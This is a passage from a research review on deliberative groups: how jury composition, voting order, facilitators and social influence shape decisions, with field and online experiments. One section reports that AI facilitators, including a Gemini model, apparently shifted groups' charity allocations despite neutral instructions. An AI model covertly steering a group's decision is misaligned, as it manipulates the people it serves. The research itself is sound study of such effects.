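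This doesn't by itself show that composition decides verdicts, because if the evidence is strong, most members of any jury will favour the same verdict at the start and return it at the end. Composition matters when people who have seen the same trial would disagree about the verdict.

Devine and colleagues estimate that a jury of 12 will probably convict if at least ten members initially favour conviction and probably acquit if no more than seven do, while eight or nine makes the result a toss-up. Suppose two-thirds of all eligible jurors would favour conviction after seeing a particular trial. Juries drawn at random from them could easily reach opposite verdicts, because about 18 per cent would start with at least ten votes for conviction, 37 per cent with seven or fewer, and 45 per cent with eight or nine.

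These thresholds come mostly from mock juries, which may be more lenient than real ones. Kalven and Zeisel found that evenly split juries convicted in five of ten cases, and a later study of real juries found convictions in 71 per cent of 24 cases. A lower threshold would change the percentages in the example, but some juries would still fall on each side of it by chance.

A jury's movement toward one verdict also tends to reinforce itself. In 1981, Norbert Kerr found that the direction in which the first juror changed sides predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. Juries moved slowly at first and faster as they approached agreement, and they seldom reversed direction. An early change of mind might therefore decide a close case, although it could also reflect the strength of the arguments.

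### Straw votes and the harshest verdict

When a jury is close to evenly split, the way it takes its first vote can affect the result. In a 1988 experiment, James Davis and other psychologists formed evenly split mock juries and varied who voted first. The juries acquitted in 75 per cent of cases when the members who favoured acquittal voted first, 61 per cent when those who favoured conviction voted first, and 69 per cent when everyone voted at once.

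The pressure fell mainly on the first person to vote for the other side. When the vote came before any discussion, a juror who favoured acquittal and voted fourth, after three votes of "guilty", was five times as likely to change sides as one who voted at the same time as everyone else. This did not happen when the vote came after five minutes of discussion. Jurors who favoured conviction changed sides unusually often in both cases.

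Davis and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 1989 in juries split four to two. When the two minority jurors voted first, the third juror, who belonged to the majority, was much more likely to switch sides than in a simultaneous vote. These jurors resembled the third speaker at Goodin's table, but had less reason to defer because everyone on the jury had received the same evidence. Devine and colleagues conclude that voting order probably changes individual jurors' minds, but that its effect on verdicts is less clear.

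Jurors can also be more or less harsh depending on which charge or verdict they consider first. In 1984, Davis and colleagues asked mock juries to decide three charges. The juries convicted more often on the middle charge, aggravated battery, if they had started with the most serious charge rather than the least serious. Juries that had already convicted on one charge were more likely to convict on the next.

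Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien (1986), in *Considering the Harshest Verdict First*, used two mock murder trials to examine whether the order in which people consider possible verdicts affects their decision. They expected people to test the first verdict they considered and interpret the evidence in its favour. As they predicted, participants gave harsher verdicts when told to start with the harshest one, which is the usual order in real murder trials.

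How the same six people are first grouped can affect their decision. In 1995, Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori formed six-person mock juries for a case that could carry the death penalty, with four members on one side and two on the other. Half the juries met as a single group and usually chose death. The others first split into two groups of three, with both minority members in the same group, and then met together. None of these juries chose death, and most failed to agree. The two minority members had been a majority in their small group, which probably made it easier for them to hold out.

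Devine and colleagues found that jurors' personalities and attitudes affected verdicts mainly when researchers had made juries unusually uniform. They expect such effects to be weak when the evidence clearly favours one side. Most randomly selected juries are not that uniform, but they can still split closely, which is when the order of voting matters most.

### Women's influence and the decision rule

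A member's influence can depend on who else is present and on how the group decides. For *Gender, Deliberation, and Natural Resource Governance*, Clayton, Dulani and colleagues formed groups of six people in 90 communities near forest reserves in Malawi. Each community had seven groups, one for each possible number of women from zero to six. Members voted privately on policies to reduce deforestation, discussed them with a moderator and voted privately again.

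The average woman had more influence when her group contained more women, as judged both by an observer who didn't know the hypothesis and by the members in a secret vote. When women were in the majority, the group's decision was also more likely to match what women had wanted beforehand. Women didn't speak much longer in these groups, but the members raised different arguments. They talked more often about subjects such as cooking, for which villagers use charcoal from the forest, and less often about enforcement.

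Clayton and colleagues also summarise laboratory experiments in the United States by Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg. In these experiments, women were more likely to speak when the group contained more women and decided by majority rule. Under that rule, each additional woman adds a vote, which plausibly gives women more confidence and others more reason to listen. A unanimity rule gives even a single woman a veto, which could partly compensate for having few women in the group. The effect of composition may therefore depend on the decision rule, and results from polls that require no decision may not apply to groups that must make one.

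### Explaining the gap between polls and juries

*Deliberative Distortions?* attributes the mild results of deliberative polls to three design features. Participants don't have to make a collective decision, organisers discourage them from saying which policy they prefer, and random assignment gives each group a mix of people and views. The study acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence on the effect of each feature.

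Private answers are the least convincing explanation. Anonymous opinions became more extreme in Colorado, and making people's answers public made no difference in the 2004 and 2005 experiments. Research on juries is mixed. Kerr and Robert MacCoun found in 1985 that secret and public ballots led to similar verdicts when the case clearly favoured one side. In close cases, public voting made six-person juries less likely to end without a verdict, but made 12-person juries more likely to.

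Balanced information probably helps, but its contribution is hard to isolate. Colorado Politics (2026) describes one of Fishkin's deliberations, in which Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Fishkin points to evidence participants saw about the taxes these immigrants pay and their low crime rates. In Finland, however, the share of correct answers on an immigration quiz rose by about 20 percentage points in both like-minded and mixed groups, and people who learned more did not change their opinions more. Factual knowledge therefore can't explain why group composition mattered there, though arguments that the quiz didn't cover might.

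Mixed membership is the best explanation for the lack of polarization in deliberative polls. Finns with restrictive views moved much further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones, even though both kinds of group had the same briefing and rules. In juries, composition mattered mainly when the jury was unusually uniform. But mixed membership doesn't explain why deliberative polls differ from juries, since random selection usually makes juries mixed too.

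That contrast probably comes more from the need for a verdict. A jury split seven to five must still reach a single answer, whereas a deliberative poll can report that 58 per cent were in favour. The poll also combines the answers of many small groups, so the total may barely change if one group's members pull it to the left and another's pull it to the right.

The size of a group affects how likely it is to start with a different majority from the public's. If 55 per cent of the public favours a proposal, a random group of 12 will start with a majority against it about 26 per cent of the time. The figure is about 14 per cent for a citizens' assembly of 90 and about 1 per cent for a deliberative poll of 500. Organisers can reduce this risk by selecting members to match the public's opinions as well as its age and sex. Otherwise, on a closely divided question, an assembly may start with a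 majority that opposes the public's and then have to agree on a recommendation.

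## How far does the facilitator steer the result?

A small group's facilitator decides who speaks next, which remarks to follow up and when to move on. Two groups with the same mix of opinions could therefore end up with different opinions because they had different facilitators. Two field experiments in Africa tested this by randomly assigning facilitators to discussions about oil or gas revenue. In São Tomé and Príncipe, who facilitated the discussion seemed to matter a great deal, while in Tanzania the facilitator's views made no detectable difference.

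### Leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe held a National Forum on how to spend its oil revenue, with 148 discussion groups at 56 sites. Discussion leaders were randomly assigned to groups, and Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2007), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used this to measure the leaders' influence. They found that in many cases the leader's identity accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes.

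*Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports that the leaders were public officials and civil society figures, some of whom led more than one group. Without this repetition, nobody could separate a leader's effect from the peculiarities of the group. When leaders run several groups each, researchers can calculate each leader's average result and measure how much of the total variation lies between these averages. This share, called R-squared, is 0 if all leaders have the same average and 1 if leaders differ but each leader's groups all reach the same result.

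Humphreys and colleagues supplement the paper with a note on interpreting the R-squared and a confidence interval for it. The figure needs careful reading, and in one respect a third is larger than it sounds. The blog post *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me* (2024) gives the example of two states of equal size, one that votes 55 per cent Democratic and one that votes 55 per cent Republican. Their politics are very different, yet the state people live in accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in their votes. Suppose, similarly, that there are two equally common types of discussion leader, and that each group accepts or rejects a proposal. For the type of leader to account for a third of the variation, groups would have to accept the proposal 79 per cent of the time under one type and 21 per cent under the other.

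But part of the share can be due to chance, because averages over a few groups differ even if leaders have no influence. If 37 leaders had run four groups each, who led the group would account for about 24 per cent of the variation on average, even if no leader affected the result. The observed share should therefore be compared with the shares found when a computer repeatedly shuffles the leaders among the groups.

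A leader could also change a group's report without changing anyone's mind. Members might say what they think an official wants to hear, or the leader might summarise the discussion inaccurately. The São Tomé data came from group reports, not private questionnaires, so a large leader effect could arise in any of these ways.

Humphreys and colleagues found that opinions moved toward the leaders' own preferences, which suggests persuasion. However, they recorded those preferences a week after the meetings, when the groups might already have influenced their leaders. They consider this unlikely because leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. Their estimate of the effect of leader identity doesn't depend on this argument, because it didn't require knowing what any leader thought.

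### Facilitators in Tanzania

*Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-day deliberative poll on Tanzania's newly discovered natural gas, held in April 2015. The 370 participants came from a nationally representative sample and had already watched a half-hour video on the policy options. Organisers randomly divided them into 25 groups of about 15 and reshuffled the groups halfway through. Participants discussed four topics and questioned panels of experts between discussions. Facilitators had instructions to encourage people to speak and to keep their own opinions to themselves. Interviewers telephoned the participants over the following weeks to ask for their views.

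Compared with a control group, people invited to the event moved 0.27 standard deviations towards exporting the gas and 0.29 away from distributing the revenue as cash. But facilitators' initial views did not predict how their participants' views moved. For each difference of one standard deviation of public opinion in a facilitator's initial view, participants' later views differed by 0.023 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.026.

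The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, so a strong pull towards the facilitator's position is unlikely. The study could still have missed an effect of about 0.07. If two facilitators' views were two points apart, an effect of that size would leave their participants about 0.15 apart, more than half of the event's total effect on support for exporting gas.

This test also covers only influence towards the facilitator's own opinion. A facilitator who lets confident speakers dominate may push a group in a direction unrelated to their own views. The São Tomé method would detect this influence if it recurred across a leader's groups. Sandefur and colleagues could not use that method because each facilitator led only one session on each topic. Instead, they tested whether the groups' later opinions differed by more than chance would explain, and found no significant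 difference.

That result is reassuring, but a simple calculation shows how large an effect could go undetected. Suppose individual opinions within a group have a standard deviation of 1, and facilitators shift the opinions of their groups of 15 by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.18. Facilitators would then account for only 3 per cent of the variation between individuals but a third of the variation between group averages, because averaging over 15 people removes most of the individual differences. A test that compared 25 such groups on one topic would detect the facilitators' effect less than half the time. The São Tomé and Tanzanian results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

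Sandefur and colleagues also looked for the other two kinds of influence, which they call "self-censorship" and "false relay". They compared facilitators' initial opinions with summaries of each group's views, written by independent note-takers and by the facilitators themselves. They report no relationship, but their results table contains a clearly significant negative one. One set of summaries was less favourable to a policy when the facilitator had initially favoured it, though the table's column headings and the text differ on whether note-takers or facilitators wrote that set. This negative relationship is the opposite of facilitators exaggerating the group's agreement with them, but it does suggest that summaries were not a perfect substitute for asking participants.

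### Why the two experiments might differ

The experiments differed in who led the groups, in what the researchers measured and in how they looked for influence.

| | São Tomé and Príncipe | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Public officials and civil society figures | Trained facilitators with instructions to stay mostly passive |
| Outcome | Group reports | Individuals' private answers, weeks later |
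| Leaders' own views | Recorded a week after the discussions | Recorded before the discussions |
| Main test | Whether results varied with the leader's identity | Whether participants moved towards the facilitator's view |

Sandefur and colleagues expected several features of their design to limit the facilitators' influence: training and supervision, balanced briefing materials, private answers and no need for consensus. The private answers were probably important, because a participant who had deferred to the facilitator in the room could still give their own opinion by telephone, and no facilitator could misreport it. The delay also gave any temporary influence time to fade.

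The video and the expert panels may also have helped because participants could compare a facilitator's remarks with information from elsewhere, and questions that the group couldn't answer went to the experts. Members have more reason to follow a leader who is the best-informed person in the room. In a laboratory experiment that Spada and Vreeland describe, moderators whom participants saw as more expert were more persuasive.

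Neither field experiment varied any of these features, so they can't show which mattered. The countries, topics and participants differed too. An experiment that kept the Tanzanian design but asked a randomly chosen half of the groups for a joint report would isolate one possible cause. The earlier research on juries gives some reason to expect that the need for a verdict would matter.

### Moderators who take sides

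Spada and Vreeland isolated one part of a facilitator's behaviour by telling moderators what to say. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale discussed two decisions about their own coursework, in 24 groups of four to six. The students didn't know they were in an experiment. They voted by secret ballot, and the majority's choice bound the whole class.

In some groups the moderator read three statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end of a 15-minute discussion. These moderators also nodded when students agreed with that option and shook their heads when students disagreed. Otherwise they could not intervene, and several said afterwards that the script had left them feeling paralysed. Neutral moderators read three statements at the same points but expressed no opinion.

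| Moderator's position | Votes for three short papers | Votes for a midterm and a final exam |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 83% | 94% |
| In favour of this option | 97% | 100% |
| In favour of the alternative | about 62% | about 74% |

Moderators who argued for the less popular option moved roughly a fifth of the votes in both decisions. The effect of arguing for the more popular option was less certain because few students were left to persuade. In every condition, most students still voted for the option that was popular without a moderator's help. A shift of 20 percentage points would have reversed a 60–40 majority, but neither decision was that close.

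The size of the effect is uncertain. Moderators who favoured the less popular writing option increased its support by between 18 and 57 points, depending on the statistical method and on which other characteristics the researchers took into account. Spada and Vreeland treat the 107 students as independent because they formed the groups at random, but students in the same discussion may change their minds together. With only 24 groups, the evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest.

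Each scripted moderator both endorsed an option and gave an argument for it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. If students responded to the argument, the moderator acted partly as another participant offering a reason, which is not obviously a distortion. If they responded to the endorsement, they were deferring to a graduate student's authority on a question about their own workload.

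A procedural rule had an effect of similar size in the first discussion. In some groups, students could speak for only one minute at a time, and nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to. This rule raised support for the less popular writing option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator said, but had no clear effect on the second decision, where the minority was tiny. A facilitator may therefore influence a vote by enforcing turns, without expressing a preference. Farrar, Green and colleagues, by contrast, found no robust difference between active and passive moderators in 2009, but those moderators did not express their views.

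Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, found similar influence outside the classroom. They randomly placed union leaders in discussions among workers in Myanmar about an upcoming minimum wage negotiation. The leaders built consensus around the policy their union preferred. They had a cause and were skilled at promoting it, so the result is weak evidence about trained neutral facilitators. It is more relevant to local development meetings and participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, one of the two researchers behind the Yale experiment saw moderators of budget meetings interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants.

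### AI systems that help groups find an answer

An AI system can follow the same instructions in hundreds of groups, which makes it easier to test how a facilitator's behavior affects results. Several recent experiments use a hidden profile, a task in which each member has different information and the group can identify the best option only by combining it. Because one option is objectively best, researchers can measure whether facilitation improves the decision.

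In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three chose between candidates for an academic job. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It was not told which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without the facilitator, 15 unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of the 46 groups where it wrote to the whole group and 26 of the 46 where it wrote privately to each member.

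A facilitator with no opinion on the answer can therefore greatly affect a group's conclusion. It is less clear how the system did this. Groups that received public messages revealed an average of 2.3 pieces of private information about the best candidate, while groups without a facilitator revealed 1.7. Groups that received private messages revealed 1.9, not significantly more than unfacilitated groups, yet did just as well as those that received public messages. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since only unanimous groups counted as correct, some of the improvement may reflect better coordination instead of better judgment.

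An earlier and larger experiment found no such improvement. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to choose the best city for a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message asking members to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator. The AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on the final decision. The two experiments used different models, tasks and methods of facilitation, any of which might explain the different results.

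AI assistance may also fail to overcome differences in status. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. In some groups an AI system posted arguments against the majority's view, and in others it passed on the junior member's opinion as its own message. Overall, 80 per cent of decisions matched the seniors' preferences, and neither intervention appeared to change this. With so few groups, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

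Senior members discounted the messages because they thought no human had written them. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* describes a survey in which people similarly rated a facilitator's message as less warm and less competent when the same wording was labeled as coming from an AI. An AI facilitator may therefore have less personal authority than a public official, but it can still affect which proposals a group notices.

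### Steering without a correct answer

Dividing money between charities has no correct answer, so it is harder to call any influence on the result an improvement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to split a real donation budget between three charities. The main experiment had 675 participants. Each group held one discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with an AI facilitator that looked for problems such as premature agreement.

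Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, which was already high, but both changed how much some charities received. The Global Fund for Women received 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising facilitator than with none, and 5.5 points less with the other facilitator. An equal split would give each charity about 33%. People still preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members did not participate more equally.

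Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators steered groups by repeating what members had said. Restating an unusual proposal gave the group a specific number to react to and perhaps made the proposal seem more reasonable. A similar problem occurs in models of speaking order, where people count an opinion again each time they hear it. Parisi and colleagues based their explanation on reading transcripts, not on an experiment that varied repetition. They also describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory, so the size of the shifts needs confirmation.

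A smaller experiment with 204 people gave the same instructions to AI models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, shifted money towards an animal welfare charity. The choice of model may therefore influence a group's decision even when an organiser writes neutral instructions.

Using one AI facilitator for every group also changes how much facilitation can shift the average result. If 25 human facilitators shift their groups in unrelated directions, most of the shifts cancel out. With a standard deviation of 0.18 for each group, as in the earlier calculation, the standard deviation of the average shift is only 0.036. A single AI system that shifted every group by 0.18 in the same direction would shift the average by 0.18. Adding more groups would then make the result look more precise without removing the bias.

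This possibility makes it hard to interpret the results of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts a group statement from participants' opinions and revises it after they criticise the draft. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarises experiments in which the machine outperformed human mediators at finding common ground and left groups less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minorities more than their share, so an organiser who stopped after the first draft would have published a different balance of views.

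In a representative British sample, different groups also moved in the same direction on certain topics. The best arguments may have persuaded them, or the mediator may have influenced them all in the same way. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign similar groups to mediators that use different models or instructions, then compare their members' final opinions.

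## Does a deliberation come out the same when it is run again?

Running the same deliberation with several groups in parallel directly tests whether it has a single endpoint, but few organisers of mini-publics can afford to do this. Researchers have more often repeated a simpler process, in which people online see what others chose before them but never talk to each other. These experiments show how much identical groups can diverge when people influence each other without giving reasons.

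### The same songs in eight separate worlds

In the Music Lab experiments, 14,341 people, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads.

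*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no download counts. Other participants were split into separate "worlds" and saw how often each song had been downloaded in their own world. The best songs never did very badly in any world and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. It varied still more between worlds in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity.

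The worlds might have become more alike if the experiment had continued. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In the first experiment, the rank correlation between a song's popularity and its quality rose from between 0.57 and 0.69 in the earlier half to between 0.73 and 0.81 in the later half. Samples of the same size from people who saw no download counts gave about 0.79 for the later half, so by then popularity in the worlds matched quality nearly as closely as it did when people chose independently.

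In the second experiment, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds. In the eighth, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that ranked first in the other seven. This could be chance or a lasting accident.

### When a false start corrects itself

Van de Rijt explains the correction with an example. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose option A over option B without knowing what others chose, but 95 per cent of the first people to choose happen to pick A. If the next wave of people give equal weight to their own inclination and the crowd's choices, 55 per cent of them choose A. Once this second wave is as large as the first, A's total share is 75 per cent, so only 45 per cent of the next wave choose it, and B eventually overtakes A.

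A's lead can last only if people who see it choose A at least as often as the people before them did. The Pólya urn just meets this condition, because when 60 per cent of the balls are red, the chance of drawing red is also 60 per cent. People who give some weight to their own inclination do not meet it. Under the halfway rule in the example, A's share eventually returns to 15 per cent, whatever the first people chose.

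Van de Rijt tested this with 5,068 people and seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, songs, election candidates and environmental measures. Among people who didn't see what others had chosen, between 31 and 41 per cent picked the less popular option in each pair. Another group saw false counts showing that this option had received about 93 per cent of earlier choices. The counts then changed as real participants chose. About half of the first 100 people picked the option with the false lead, but in all seven cases the other option eventually won a majority.

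In a further version of the experiment, each person saw only what two earlier participants had chosen, so if both had picked A, the next person could not choose B. The false lead did last in two of the seven cases in this version. Hiding an alternative held it back more than showing that it was unpopular. By analogy, leaving an option out of a briefing may have a more lasting effect on a mini-public than an early show of hands.

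One experiment that van de Rijt reanalyses closely resembles Goodin's table, where people announce their answers in turn and keep their evidence private. In 2007 Jacob Goeree and other economists asked groups of 20 or 40 people in a laboratory to guess which of two urns the computer was drawing from, one with more red balls and the other with more blue. Each person saw one ball privately, along with every earlier guess. As at Goodin's table, perfect reasoners would soon copy earlier guesses and could become stuck on the wrong answer.

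Real participants copied less than that. When about 90 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 per cent of people guessed wrong, and when 64 per cent were wrong, 57 per cent did. People relied on their own ball more than the theory recommends, so their guesses kept giving new information to those after them. This mistake made the group's errors easier to correct. Goodin's group has only twelve members, though, and might finish before its errors were corrected.

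An early lead gained by chance is most likely to last when the options are almost equally attractive. *The marginal majority effect* (2024) compares the pull of a slight majority with the difference in quality between two options. Suppose 45 per cent of people would choose A without knowing which option is ahead. If learning that A is narrowly ahead raises this to 55 per cent, A can keep its lead indefinitely. If the share rises only to 48 per cent, A falls behind. The study's data fit this account. Options could lock in when the pull of a slight majority was larger than the quality difference, and otherwise the process corrected itself.

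### Party lines on unfamiliar issues

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on political opinions with a total of 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. Each experiment had ten separate worlds. Participants said whether they agreed with statements that might become controversial, on subjects such as cryptocurrencies and robot lawyers. The researchers had tested the statements beforehand to find ones on which people had few settled opinions.

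In two worlds, participants answered without information about others. In the other eight, they saw each statement in blue if Democrats in their world had so far been more likely to agree with it, in red if Republicans had, and in purple if the parties were equal. Their answers then helped determine the colour the next person saw.

One of the experiments was a survey of 2,271 people. In the two worlds without influence, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any of the 20 statements. Clear partisan divisions appeared in the worlds with influence. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the share who agreed with a statement differed between the parties by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 10 without influence. Among people with a weaker party identity, the average difference was 21 points, compared with 8.

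On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about student character and most Republicans opposed it, while in four others it was the other way round. These reversals are striking because many of the gaps between the parties were large. Chance alone can reverse a small gap, so the number 13 would not mean much by itself. Someone who knew only one world could easily have concluded that an issue was naturally Democratic or Republican.

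The party gap among the first ten people to respond to a statement in a world predicted the gap among everyone who followed, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was still 0.65 when Macy and colleagues compared the first ten only with people who came after the first 100. Opinions in the worlds without influence predicted the results in the other worlds less well. The paper gives this correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. The lower figure may be the share of variation explained, since 0.43 squared is about 0.18, but the early participants were the better predictor on either figure.

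The worlds also differed in which opinions went together. In one world, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely than others to think life would be better in 100 years, and in another they were more likely to think so. On average, the correlations between pairs of opinions in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in the same correlations in another.

The other experiment turned the survey into a game in which 2,310 participants could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree with each statement. After seeing the colour, they chose an explanation for their party's position, made their prediction and then gave their own opinion. The researchers expected these changes to strengthen social influence, but they weakened it. The correlation for the first ten people fell to 0.42, while the correlation with opinions formed without influence rose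 to 0.69.

Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted attention from other people's answers to the statement itself. If so, even a brief look at why a party might hold a position made the results more predictable, which is encouraging for deliberation. But the game also added a prize and a different purpose, so the experiment can't show that thinking about reasons caused this.

Unlike the worlds in Music Lab, those in the two political experiments did not move closer together over time, probably because people saw different information. In Music Lab, every download of an unpopular song raised the count that the next person saw. In the political experiments, a lead of 51 to 49 looked the same as one of 80 to 20, so a dissenting answer changed what people saw only if it reversed the lead. Macy and colleagues chose this display to keep the signal from weakening. They argue that it is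 realistic because people usually know which party supports an idea but not by how much. By the same reasoning, a facilitator who tells a group that "most of you are in favour" could make a chance early lead harder to reverse than one who reports a vote of seven to six.

### What these experiments leave out

None of these results transfers directly to a citizens' assembly. The researchers chose unfamiliar songs and issues, where chance events early on should matter most, whereas people deliberating about abortion or taxes usually arrive with more developed views.

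Participants also couldn't explain their answers, so someone who noticed a serious flaw in a popular proposal could only register one answer against it. If people can argue, a good objection might change the result even when it comes late, which would make separate runs more alike. But talking can also increase the pressure to conform. Macy and colleagues expect that social influence would have been much stronger if participants had been in a chat room.

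### The same jury twice

A jury can't ordinarily repeat a deliberation as if for the first time, because its members recognise each other. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, partly solved this problem by changing the pseudonyms that members of an online jury saw for one another. The same people could then judge a similar case together without realising that they had deliberated together before. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that the study included 259 trials and 1,403 participants, who deliberated by text message.

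The researchers found that juries were as consistent as individuals. According to JD Supra, juries made the same decision in both cases about 63 per cent of the time. Earlier work on social influence had suggested that chance events early in a discussion would lead the same jury to different decisions. The researchers also formed "nominal groups" by combining the separate opinions of people who had not talked to each other, and these were consistent only about 46 per cent of the time.

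A rate of 63 per cent is not high. If each case had two possible verdicts, juries that tossed a coin would repeat their verdict half the time, and juries with a 75 per cent chance of reaching one particular verdict would do so 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). The result is good evidence that discussion did not make people less consistent than they already were, but not that a jury's verdict is nearly certain before it meets. Some changes of verdict may also have been justified, since the two cases were similar but not identical.

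The consistency came partly from group polarization. Hu and colleagues found that juries reached consensus by strengthening the opinion that most members held at the start. This helps a jury reach the same result again if it starts with the same majority each time. But discussion would push two juries with different members further apart if they started with opposite majorities.

Hardening can't be the whole explanation, because a jury that always confirmed its initial majority would be exactly as consistent as a vote taken before the discussion. Something else, perhaps memory, must explain the advantage over groups that never talked. The new pseudonyms concealed who had been in the earlier discussion, but jurors could still remember the arguments and what they had concluded. If chance had led them to a verdict in the first discussion, they could have carried it into the second. Reconvened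 juries may therefore look more consistent than they would if their members had forgotten the first discussion.

An earlier experiment with the same method suggests that consistency also depends on the task. In *Did It Have To End This Way?*, Whiting, Blaising and colleagues (2019) studied team fracture, when a team's members no longer want to work together. They asked members privately whether they would work with the same team again, then compared the answers of teams that had unknowingly met twice. On a creative task, the second result was no more like the first than expected by chance. Results rarely changed on a problem with a correct answer or on a task that required teams to resolve conflicting opinions.

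Deliberation is more like resolving a conflict of opinion than doing a creative task, so this result supports the finding on juries. But Whiting and colleagues measured whether people wanted to stay together, not what they decided, and a team could get on well both times and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Three Scottish juries on wind farms

Testing whether different people would reach the same endpoint requires separate groups. *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation* (Thompson, Escobar and colleagues, 2021) compared three citizens' juries, with 47 members in total, held in Scottish towns in 2013 and 2014. All three considered what principles should guide decisions about wind farms, with the same facilitators and the same programme over two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart.

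On the first Saturday, jurors heard one witness give an overview of energy and climate change, then two pairs of witnesses argue for and against wind power and wind farms. On the second, they discussed the issues and agreed on a list of principles. They answered questionnaires at the start and end of each day. The table gives each jury's average attitude to wind power, on a scale from −12 (most negative) to 12 (most positive).

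| Jury | Local wind farms | Start | After the evidence | After the break | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (15 people) | None built or proposed | 2.73 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 0.87 |
| Helensburgh (14 people) | One proposed | 0.43 | −6.57 | −6.36 | −8.21 |
| Aberfeldy (18 people) | A large one in operation | 4.28 | 3.22 | 2.11 | 2.28 |

All three juries became less favourable to wind power. Favourability fell by about two points in both Coldstream and Aberfeldy, so the difference between them hardly changed, but it fell by more than eight points in Helensburgh. The gap between the most and least favourable juries grew from 3.9 points to 10.5, although they had gone through almost the same process.

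Most of the change happened on the first Saturday. Across the three juries, average opinion fell by 3.1 points that day, hardly moved during the break and fell by another 0.8 on the second Saturday. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a Queensland jury that also changed its mind mainly before the formal discussion. Talking may still have mattered, because the Scottish jurors worked in groups on questions for the witnesses, chatted over lunch and knew they would later have to defend their views. Thompson and colleagues mention an Irish mini-public in 2011 whose members changed their opinions more than a control group that received the same information without meeting.

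Thompson and colleagues attribute the Helensburgh jury's result partly to who was on it. The recruitment company found that the people who did not turn up were mostly moderate supporters of wind energy. The jury had ten men and four women, and its one consistent supporter of wind farms reported feeling like "the only one". Several jurors said that the group's discussions had backed up their opinions.

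The jurors' starting answers complicate this account. Helensburgh's average was close to neutral, and its members' attitudes to wind power varied more than those in either of the other juries, with a standard deviation of 7.5 compared with 5.8 in Coldstream and 4.1 in Aberfeldy. The jury may have lacked moderate supporters, but its members didn't begin in agreement. By the end of the first day, the standard deviation in Helensburgh had fallen to 4.2. Some members became more favourable during the process, so not everyone simply became more extreme.

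Local circumstances could also explain the difference. The authorities had already rejected another wind farm near Helensburgh, although many jurors didn't know about it or about the new proposal. The town is near a nuclear submarine base that employs many people, and several jurors repeatedly argued for nuclear power, as did one of the witnesses. The comparison is also flawed because two of Coldstream's five witnesses were different from those at the other juries.

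Because each town had only one jury, nobody can separate the effects of location, membership and chance. A second jury in Helensburgh could have shown whether such a large fall would happen there again. The study does show that standardising the programme and the facilitators isn't enough to make juries finish with similar opinions.

The juries' written principles may not show some of this disagreement. The principles supported greater benefits for communities and local economies, and the juries were not voting for or against wind farms. The principles did differ on public involvement in decisions, which Coldstream and Aberfeldy raised but Helensburgh did not. Whether two deliberations came out the same can therefore depend on whether we compare their recommendations or their members' private answers.

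### Pairs of juries and 36 workshops

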